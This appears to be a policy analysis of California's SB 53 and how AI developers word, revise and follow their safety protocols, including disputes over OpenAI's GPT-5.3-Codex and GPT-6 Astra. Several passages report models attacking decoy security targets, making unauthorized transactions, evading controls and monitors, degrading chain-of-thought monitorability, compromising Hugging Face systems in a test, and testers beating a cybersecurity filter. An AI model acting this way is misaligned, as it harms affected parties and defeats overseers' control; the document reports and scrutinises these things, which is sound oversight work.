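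OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, arguing that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand. This position is sensible but awkward in Europe, where the same document serves as OpenAI's summary for the European Union's code of practice on AI. Under that code, which METR quotes, companies are supposed to define measurable tiers for every systemic risk they identify. SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it approaches thresholds, so OpenAI may have written its tiers more for the European code than for SB 53.

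The larger gap is that the framework doesn't require any particular safeguard when a model reaches a given tier. It describes in some detail what a middle-tier biological model can do, but OpenAI promises only "appropriate" safeguards that reduce the risk to a level it considers acceptable.

The tests are also hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a tier, but it doesn't publish them in the framework, and the final decision rests on the "holistic judgment" described earlier. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for using judgment. A test can help rule out a dangerous ability without being able to prove that a model has it, so a company that followed the scores mechanically would sometimes be wrong.

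OpenAI writes in its framework that it *has* treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. This is one of the most reassuring passages in the document, but it describes past behavior rather than making a promise, so OpenAI could be less cautious next time without breaking its word. Changing "have treated" to "will treat" would make it one of the document's strongest commitments.

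OpenAI uses variants of "as appropriate" to qualify its promises about outside advice, the use of risk tiers, safeguards and updates to its model reports. The framework states only that OpenAI "may solicit" input from outside experts, which it could do without a framework.

The firmest promises are about procedure. OpenAI says it will assess the framework at least once every 12 months, present material changes to a committee of its foundation's board, and write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what might make that reasoning fail. An investigator could easily show a violation if that written justification didn't exist.

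### How the other companies word their protocols

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published protocols before SB 53 took effect. *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, dates Google DeepMind's then-current version to September 2025, Meta's to July and xAI's to August. METR quotes passages from each protocol.

A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for biological and similar weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale," compared with a world without generative AI. Two careful analysts could easily differ by a factor of a hundred in their estimates of that harm, because applying the threshold means estimating how many people would try to build a weapon, how many would succeed because of the model, and how many would die.

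Meta describes scenarios that are easier to test. In one, small groups with low or moderate skill can consistently carry out complex biological procedures in a laboratory. Researchers could test this by giving volunteers a model and harmless materials. Meta says it will stop developing a model that reaches its highest risk level if it can't reduce the risk. That action is firm, but Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. If a rival's model already gave the same help, Meta could argue that its own model enabled nothing new.

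xAI uses more numbers than most companies, but its protocol introduces them as thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize."

Anthropic wrote a separate document for SB 53, its Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Anthropic, it covers cyberattacks, the same four kinds of weapons as OpenAI's framework, sabotage by AI models and loss of control, and it sorts models' abilities into tiers. Gallagher objects that the framework attaches no binding safeguards to those tiers. If so, Anthropic and OpenAI independently designed their legal documents the same way, describing dangers in detail but setting few fixed consequences.

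A company may also have a precise trigger and keep it secret. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reports that Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons-related abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, but shared the list only with selected organizations. Publishing the list might help someone build a weapon, but without it, readers of the public policy couldn't tell whether a model had any of the listed abilities.

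*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of an earlier Anthropic policy, refers to a "LeCun test" of whether the policy would be good enough if other companies adopted it. The name presumably comes from Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who doubts that AI poses catastrophic risks. OpenAI's framework would do badly on this test because a company that didn't take these risks seriously could copy it word for word, make careless holistic judgments and still comply.

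### Rewriting a loose promise

According to its framework, OpenAI "implements appropriate safety mitigations to address the systemic risks stemming from our models." A checkable version, limited to biological weapons and with invented tests and numbers, might be:

> If a model answers more than half of the questions on Test X correctly, OpenAI will filter every customer's requests for help with biological weapons. Before release, the filter must block at least 99% of the requests in Test Y, and the Head of Preparedness must sign a record of both results.

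Each change takes away a choice that OpenAI now has:

| Change | What OpenAI could no longer do |
|---|---|
| A score on Test X decides when the rule applies | Treat a high-scoring model as harmless because of other evidence |
| The rule names a filter | Use a different safeguard, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data |
| The filter covers every customer | Exempt biologists it trusts |
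| The filter must block 99% of Test Y | Accept a weaker filter that blocks fewer legitimate questions |
| Everything happens before release | Match a competitor's launch and finish the filter afterward |
| One executive signs | Leave the decision to a group in which nobody in particular is responsible |

Some of these choices are worth having. For example, Anthropic's voluntary policy lets trusted users work without the filters that apply to everyone else. The fixed score is the most questionable change. When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of the voluntary policy, it explained that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that this isn't strong evidence that they are dangerous. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

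Precise promises also lead to small breaches. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and listed several shortfalls, which Anthropic (2026) still includes in its log of revisions. It had finished one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic then extended the deadline to six months and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement.

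If those promises had been in a legally binding protocol, each shortfall could have been a violation. An attorney general seems very unlikely to sue over three days, but a cautious lawyer would still advise the company to write "regularly" instead of "every three months."

OpenAI could keep most of its flexibility about tests and still make the rest of the promise firm. It could commit to a particular safeguard for any model it can't show is below the threshold, and announce which tests it will use before it runs them. It could then replace worse tests with better ones, but uncertainty about the results would count against releasing the model without the safeguard.

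### Why a binding promise may be a smaller one

A company that is deciding whether to make a promise can compare what it gains with what the promise may cost. Let *R* be the value of the reputation it gains and *C* the expected cost of keeping the promise, including delays and lost customers. Let *p* be the chance that the company breaks the promise and suffers for it, and *F* the resulting loss. It makes sense to promise if

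*R* > *C* + *pF*

Suppose a company is considering a promise to hold back a model until its filter works. The promise would improve its reputation by $20 million and cost $15 million to keep. If the promise is voluntary, there is a 10% chance of a breach that brings $30 million worth of bad publicity, which adds $3 million to the expected cost. The total expected cost is $18 million, less than the $20 million benefit, so the company makes the promise.

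If the promise becomes binding under SB 53, the maximum fine of $1 million for one violation adds only $100,000 to the expected cost, so the company would still make the promise. But a lawsuit might also bring legal fees, testimony by executives and headlines about breaking the law. If these raise *F* to $100 million, the right-hand side becomes $25 million and the company would leave the promise out. So if companies are promising less because of SB 53, they probably fear the lawsuit more than the fine.

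Instead of dropping the promise, the company can reduce *C* by promising something easier, or reduce *p* by using vague words that make a breach hard to prove. Vagueness is especially tempting because few readers notice it, so the company keeps most of *R*.

A company can also make a strong promise and then decide that the condition triggering it hasn't been met. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He didn't think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. The pressure existed even without a legal penalty, because keeping the promise could have meant a very expensive delay.

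There are reasons to expect companies to promise more than this suggests. The statutes require protocols to cover certain topics, so a company cannot leave out thresholds or safeguards altogether. Groups such as METR and the Future of Life Institute also compare the protocols side by side, so a company with an obviously weak one may damage its reputation. This pressure discourages companies from omitting subjects more than it discourages vague wording.

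Staff may influence these promises more than fines do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that after a few recruits did this, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but it is plausible because the best AI researchers are scarce, and losing a few could cost a company more than any fine under SB 53.

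Negligence law may also reduce what a company gains by leaving a safeguard out of its protocol. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts often judge whether a company took reasonable care by looking at what similar companies do. A safeguard that most developers adopt voluntarily could therefore become the standard even for a developer that never promised it.

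Voluntary promises satisfy most of these pressures just as well as binding ones. A recruit who admires a company's safety policy probably doesn't ask whether the attorney general can enforce it. A company can therefore get most of the reputational benefit from a voluntary policy and limit its legal risk by promising less in the binding protocol.

### One binding document and one voluntary one

OpenAI has both a voluntary framework and a legally binding one. Under the voluntary Preparedness Framework, a "High" model needs robust safeguards before release, and a model at the next level, "Critical," needs them during development too. A comparison with the passages METR quotes shows that the middle and top biological tiers in the binding framework use almost exactly the same descriptions as "High" and "Critical." OpenAI copied these triggers into the binding framework but left out the specific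 requirements that went with them.

Though weaker in other ways, the binding document covers harmful manipulation and a wide range of ways to lose control of a model, whereas the voluntary one's three main categories are biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The law seems to have led OpenAI to write about more risks, but not to commit to more on each one.

OpenAI says it wants the Preparedness Framework to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect its evolving practices. The voluntary framework can also use its own definition of catastrophic risk and doesn't depend on the amount of computation that went into a model. These are reasonable grounds for having a second document, but they don't explain why the legal one couldn't require a specific safeguard for a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon.

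OpenAI's binding framework may not be fully separate from its voluntary Preparedness Framework. The binding framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details on how OpenAI decides whether to release a model, and it states that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices." An attorney general could argue that OpenAI had made at least that appendix part of its legal protocol. OpenAI would answer that it named only one document as its framework under SB 53, and it would probably win. Breaking the voluntary framework could still be illegal if OpenAI had misled the public about whether it was following that framework.

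When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it cited its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Before the law took effect, it wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law and kept the older policy voluntary. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticized Anthropic for being the first to create a weaker alternative of this kind. Calvin complained that the framework contained no binding provisions on models Anthropic uses internally. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

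The best evidence for Amodei's side may be a goal that Anthropic set in February 2026. The company wanted to build an internal method for finding ways around its filters on chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. The company set a deadline of January 1, 2027, and had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Anthropic announced in October that it had met the goal early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

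This goal has a test and a deadline, so it is easier to check than most of OpenAI's binding framework. But a company that was only moderately confident of meeting the deadline would have been foolish to set it if missing it could lead to a lawsuit. Research goals like this one therefore fit well in voluntary documents. The case for keeping commitments voluntary is weaker for safeguards that a company already knows how to provide.

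A legislature could require the binding protocol to be at least as strict as any other safety policy the company publishes. But the company might then weaken or withdraw its voluntary policy.

### How Anthropic weakened its own rules

A company can usually withdraw a voluntary promise whenever it likes. In 2018, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. According to Wildeford, it removed that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical situation.

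Anthropic's change was more elaborate. On February 24, 2026, the company replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. The main differences, drawn from the new text and from Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, were:

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that aren't ready in time | Anthropic implied that it would pause, but a footnote let it relax its standards if competitors didn't meet similar ones | No general promise to pause; Anthropic promises delays only in two situations that depend on competitors |
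| Security against theft by foreign states | Part of Anthropic's own commitments for more capable future models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold and no promise of such a case |
| Risks covered | Included radiological and nuclear weapons, with cyberattacks under assessment | Removed all three and added sabotage by AI systems |
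| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | In place | Anthropic promises to maintain or improve them |
| Public reporting | Reports centered on particular models | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay such models until they match competitors' safety, if all the relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic admits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it will often lack the information to know whether it is in either situation. Neither promise applies when a competitor is close behind and careless, which is probably when a company would most want to skip a safeguard.

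Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that one company can't control the total risk from AI. If it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would determine how fast AI develops, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also cited the difficulty of telling whether a model has crossed a threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security requirements that a company might be unable to meet alone.

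Anthropic ran into the problem with thresholds two weeks before the rewrite, when it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Rather than rely only on that decision, Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks, and the rewrite then removed the threshold.

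Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely felt it had broken its word. Karnofsky replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments. But he conceded that people could easily have gotten the impression that Anthropic had unconditionally promised to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that none of the Anthropic employees they had talked to had described the policy as conditional on what other companies did.

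The history of the footnote supports both of them. In 2023, it allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, extended this to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The promise had been conditional for more than a year before the rewrite, but people who remembered the original version had good reason to think the promise was stronger.

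Williams and Freund, two researchers at the think tank GovAI, were also critical at first. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. Their view later became more positive, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. But they thought Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

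That last criticism seems right. The argument about competitors explains why a company might not promise a long pause, but promising a minimum level of staffing for safety work wouldn't let a careless rival take the lead.

Anthropic made four more revisions by July, some of which strengthened the policy. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 narrowed internal scrutiny by requiring Anthropic to share fully unredacted reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. It was still current on December 2, 2026, according to Anthropic (2026).

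Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* repeatedly changed its threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant doubling the progress of AI as a whole, and that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough. Version 3.4 addressed the case where progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI tools, but the tools bring it back to the old rate. AI has then doubled the speed of research, but the policy doesn't count this as crossing the threshold, because overall progress hasn't accelerated. The distinction makes sense because the company wants to detect the start of rapid self-improvement. But Anthropic is redefining the threshold as its models improve, and it is also the company that has to respond when the threshold is crossed.

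SB 53 didn't govern these revisions, because the policy isn't Anthropic's legal protocol. Even if it were, the law probably wouldn't have prevented them, since it doesn't limit what a company can change. Anthropic's own rules for revisions are stricter than California's, because they require board approval and require publication by the effective date. Anthropic gave its reasons for version 3.0 on the day that version took effect. When it introduced its compliance framework, Anthropic wrote that the law ensures commitments "can't be abandoned quietly," though the law still allows a company to abandon them openly.

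On November 30, 2026, nine months after dropping its implied promise to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the February rewrite. But Anthropic's policy didn't require a pause outside the two situations involving competitors, and it doesn't prevent the company from ending this one before the safeguards are ready.

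## Deciding whether a company followed its protocol

To show that a company broke its protocol, someone has to establish what the protocol required and what the company did. Most of the evidence about what it did comes from the company.

### Where the evidence comes from

The easiest evidence to get is the report a developer publishes with each new frontier model. These reports can be frank. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI disclosed that testers who spent 1,375 hours attacking one of its cybersecurity filters had found six methods that beat it on every sample request. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed another universal method in about ten hours. But the company chooses the tests, the outside testers and the results to report, so readers are more likely to notice a contradiction in what it wrote than to notice that it never ran a test.

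The confidential summaries of internal risks that a company sends the state can show what it believed at the time. If the company told the Office of Emergency Services that a model could work alone for days but told the public that it couldn't, the attorney general would have strong evidence of a misleading statement. But the company also writes these summaries, and outsiders can't compare them with its protocol.

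California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state office that receives these reports must also give the public a way to report incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. At OpenAI, staff first decide whether an event counts as a safety incident and then whether the law requires a report. An incident report may show that a safeguard failed without showing whether the company broke its protocol.

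Employees can reveal what the documents leave out, such as whether a promised test took place or whether executives overruled the people who ran it. SB 53 bans retaliation and requires companies to tell staff about their rights and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets any employee ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the safety advisers' recommendations. But OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive information, so it keeps some control over what a potential whistleblower knows.

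Watchdog groups work mostly by comparing a company's public statements with each other. The Midas Project does this on its Watchtower website. Gallagher, writing for the group, describes Google's February 2026 update to the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's protocol calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities," so the group asked where they were. Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done more safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made the group suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The Midas Project pointed out the mismatch but had no power to make Google produce its records.

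The attorney general can investigate, and may be getting better at it. Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists." A small technical staff could do a lot with internal records, but it would first need a reason to ask for them. So far, the publicly known reasons have come mainly from watchdogs.

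### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking a rule about how it uses powerful models inside the company. An adjudicator would first have to decide which document bound OpenAI at the time. OpenAI's current legal protocol, the Frontier Governance Framework, didn't appear until May 28. OpenAI doesn't seem to have had a separate document for SB 53 when the law took effect, unlike Anthropic, which had announced one in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). OpenAI's published protocol was the Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, months before SB 53 became law.

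The Preparedness Framework was almost certainly OpenAI's binding protocol under SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said it was confident it complied with SB 53 and that the Midas Project had misread the framework. OpenAI did not reply that the framework was a voluntary policy unrelated to the law. That reply would apparently have left it with no published protocol, which is itself a violation. The framework fit the law poorly, because OpenAI wrote it for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, far above SB 53's thresholds.

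The disputed words are in a table where OpenAI lists, for each level of ability, the risk it creates and the safeguards it calls for. In the row for "High" ability in cybersecurity, the safeguards column includes protections "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment." Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Only the risk column mentions autonomy. OpenAI explains there that a model able to bypass technical controls could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability," undermine OpenAI's efforts to track every other risk. OpenAI uses that term for the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

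Nobody seems to dispute the main facts about the safeguards. OpenAI treated the model as "High" because it had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. The company had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but this monitoring could not stop a harmful action as it happened. OpenAI conceded in the system card that the monitoring wouldn't be adequate for a "Safeguards Report," the document in which it assesses whether its protections are sufficient.

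The Midas Project concluded that OpenAI's own rule applied to GPT-5.3-Codex and that OpenAI hadn't followed it. OpenAI answered that it had meant the rule to apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

On the wording, the Midas Project has the better argument. Readers would look in the safeguards column to find out what OpenAI must do, and that column contains no exception. Another table in the framework calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model has long-range autonomy and is "High" in *any* category. If the cybersecurity rule also depended on autonomy, OpenAI would have had little reason to write it separately. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI might make when arguing that a misaligned model couldn't cause severe harm. This suggests that low autonomy was an argument to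 make in the Safeguards Report, not a reason to skip the report.

OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, though. The safeguards are meant to minimize "the associated risk," and the misalignment risk OpenAI describes in the cybersecurity row arises together with autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from before the dispute, listed misalignment safeguards as a consequence of a "High" cybersecurity rating, but added "probably." Others were more certain once the dispute began. AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

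Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company needed grounds to think the model lacked long-range autonomy. It had no robust test for this, so it relied on rough substitutes and its own experts' judgment. According to Nolan, The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card also contains some evidence that is awkward for OpenAI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the model for the government, observed that the model was still finding new results on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of analysis.

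OpenAI's definitions of "High" capability and long-range autonomy also overlap. A model can count as "High" if it can automate a cyberattack from start to finish against a reasonably well-defended target, and OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule this out for GPT-5.3-Codex. But a model that can do this has most of what OpenAI calls long-range autonomy. The company might answer that autonomy also includes skills its cybersecurity tests didn't measure, such as deceiving people to gain access. Still, OpenAI treated the model as "High" because it was unsure, yet assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy when it was unsure about that too, and only the second assumption spared it from having to provide the safeguards.

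An adjudicator would also need to know how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model, since the rule covers only large-scale internal use. The safeguards came into question again in July, when *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Fortune, 2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly put them in place. OpenAI had a different legal protocol by then, so an adjudicator would have to determine when any breach occurred before deciding which document applied.

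### GPT-6 Astra and the missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group objected that OpenAI had published no assessment of the risk of losing control of its models. According to the article, OpenAI also hadn't published risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

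Forlini describes the Frontier Governance Framework as committing OpenAI to assign each new model a tier in each of four categories. The wording that OpenAI chose is looser:

| OpenAI's wording | Must it assign a tier? | Must it publish the tier? |
|---|---|---|
| It estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | Only where it considers this appropriate and practicable | No |
| When deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, it will "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" | Not explicitly, but it has to consult the tiers | No |
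| It documents the results of its assessments in a model report, which it equates with the transparency report under SB 53 | No | It must publish results, but the wording doesn't mention tiers |
| It publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere | No | It can choose which details |

Consulting its tiers before a release almost certainly requires OpenAI to form some view of which tier the model belongs in. But OpenAI hasn't clearly promised to record a formal tier for every category, and it hasn't promised to publish one. It hasn't written any tiers for harmful manipulation.

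The accusation is weakest for cybersecurity. The legal protocol defines its top cybersecurity tier in practically the same way as the Preparedness Framework defines "Critical," and OpenAI publicly rated Astra "Critical." Anyone with both documents can work out Astra's tier, even if OpenAI never published the number.

Whether OpenAI followed its protocol is harder to decide for loss of control. The Preparedness Framework tracks AI that improves itself, but the Midas Project says it includes no assessment of the broader risk that humans lose control of a model. However, OpenAI writes in its legal protocol that it currently estimates how likely and how severe the harm from loss of control would be. SB 53 also requires OpenAI to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model. Together, the protocol and SB 53 seem to require OpenAI to publish some result on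 loss of control, with or without a tier.

OpenAI did publish related evidence. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks. Instead of solving the task, a model could attack decoy targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests when OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra was significantly less likely to make unauthorized transactions or get around controls in simulated workplaces.

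These results concern whether a model *tries* to misbehave, while the loss-of-control tiers mostly describe what it *could* do. A model in the middle tier, for example, can reliably evade detection, including by people or programs that monitor its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting). OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside unrelated text, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). But Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's system card documents a measurable decline in how well others can monitor its chain of thought. These findings don't show which tier OpenAI thought Astra was in.

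OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said that the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with the law. SB 53 requires OpenAI to comply with the Frontier Governance Framework, because that is the document it designated, but OpenAI's description makes it sound like a guide to the Preparedness Framework.

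Whether OpenAI broke the law probably depends on records that only the company has. If it never assessed the risk of losing control of these models, it didn't follow its own protocol. If it made an assessment but published no summary, it probably violated the separate duty to publish. If the results about decoys and workplaces are that summary, it may have complied, since SB 53 doesn't require particular headings. The attorney general could answer much of this by obtaining OpenAI's internal risk report for each model.

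### The pause on Astra

A month before these accusations, OpenAI had delayed work on Astra, citing a rule it had written itself. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, said OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model was "Critical" in cybersecurity. The company paused any internal activity involving Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown, and quoted a White House official saying that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

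By August OpenAI had replaced the Preparedness Framework with the Frontier Governance Framework as its designated legal protocol. The latter includes a tier for models like Astra but no rule about halting their development. In it, OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, so it could probably have continued all its internal work on Astra without breaking SB 53. California couldn't directly enforce the rule that seems to have constrained OpenAI most.

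Whether OpenAI fully followed that rule is also debatable. It had promised to "halt further development" of a "Critical" model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls, but it never stopped all work on Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI wrote that some training and testing of the model met the new requirements, while much of the rest remained on hold. OpenAI could argue that it had specified the safeguards on August 7, which would have ended the duty to halt almost as soon as it began. A stricter reader could say that OpenAI was still working out its requirements in mid-August. The company had also expected to update the framework before any model became "Critical," but on August 18 it was still promising that update.

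The framework was only one reason for the slowdown. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, in which models learn through trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it attributed its slower pace both to the evidence about Astra and to an earlier incident in which its AI agents had compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face, during a test. On September 1, OpenAI said the two-week pause followed that incident. So the framework probably explains the special restrictions on Astra, while the broader training pause resulted at least as much from the incident.

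OpenAI reported that the measures, whatever their cause, were very expensive and delayed its research. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It didn't restart the largest training run until August 28.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework doesn't oblige OpenAI to reduce risks at all. The events of August are consistent with their argument. OpenAI itself judged that Astra might be "Critical," set the new security standard, and decided on September 1, less than four weeks after the first announcement, that its safeguards were good enough for release. But a rule can influence a company without guaranteeing that it reduces risks. OpenAI had published a description of a "Critical" model long before it built Astra, which probably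 made it harder for the company to treat Astra's test results as routine.

### Who decides what an ambiguous protocol means?

OpenAI decided first in both disputes, because it could release a model based on its own reading of its protocol and nobody had the authority to overrule it beforehand. Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's top leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. If it isn't clear whether the framework covers a model, the advisory group makes the final decision.

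The attorney general can disagree and sue the company, and a judge would then interpret the protocol. But any lawsuit would come after the release. After the first accusation, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Other companies therefore couldn't tell whether the state accepted OpenAI's reading, was preparing to challenge it or hadn't looked at it.

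A judge could borrow a rule from contract law and read an ambiguous sentence against the party that wrote it. The usual reason for the rule is that the writer could have been clearer, and that applies well here, since OpenAI could have avoided the first dispute by adding a few words about autonomy to the safeguards column. OpenAI would object that a protocol isn't a contract, and that courts often interpret penalties narrowly so that people have fair warning of what is illegal. The second objection is less convincing when the accused company wrote the rule.

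Another possibility is to ask how a reasonable reader would have understood the protocol, much as the Federal Trade Commission does with broken privacy promises. OpenAI's wording would then matter more than its intentions, and the company has admitted that its wording "could give the impression" that the safeguards were necessary regardless of autonomy.

OpenAI would prefer a judge to defer to its interpretation. Federal courts sometimes defer to government agencies' interpretations of their own ambiguous regulations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), however, the Supreme Court limited this deference to rules that remain genuinely ambiguous after a court has tried to interpret them, and it excluded explanations that an agency invents after the fact. OpenAI published its explanation with the model, before the Midas Project's accusation became news, which helps its case a little. But it also wrote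 that it had only "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. A company also has a weaker claim to deference than an agency, because it isn't a public body and it profits from the release.

SB 53 let OpenAI change the rule before relying on the exception, which could have avoided the argument about wording. Instead, OpenAI put a note in the system card and called it a clarification. If courts treated such notes as valid amendments, a company could revise a promise in the same document where it discloses that it hasn't kept that promise.

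An honest misreading wouldn't necessarily protect OpenAI, because the good-faith exception in SB 53 covers statements, not failures to follow a protocol. A judge might still impose a smaller fine for an understandable mistake.

Interpreting a protocol against the company that wrote it would help only when a sentence has more than one plausible meaning. It would do little about a phrase such as "where appropriate and practicable," which clearly leaves the decision to OpenAI. A company that expected judges to resolve every ambiguity against it would have good reason to use more such phrases. OpenAI's newer protocol has no equivalent of the safeguards rule that caused the trouble in February.

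## Penalties and lawsuits: what happens after a breach

If a judge finds that a company broke its protocol, the company owes California at most $1 million per violation. The amount depends on "the severity of the violation," according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The law's other fines have the same limit.

Severity is the only factor the clause names. California's antitrust law has the same $1 million limit but requires judges to consider factors including the number of violations, how long the misconduct lasted and whether it was willful, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16755.1*. The judge in the first SB 53 case will have to decide without such guidance how much an honest mistake should reduce a fine and whether a year-long breach is worse than a week-long one.

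SB 53 can also be enforced by only one office. Under another California law, city attorneys and county counsels can sue too, and they recover their legal costs if they win. That law requires large AI providers to help people recognize AI-generated content. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, but each day counts as a separate violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*. After 200 days, a company that ignored the law could owe $1 million, as much as one that broke SB 53 by skipping a promised test of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons.

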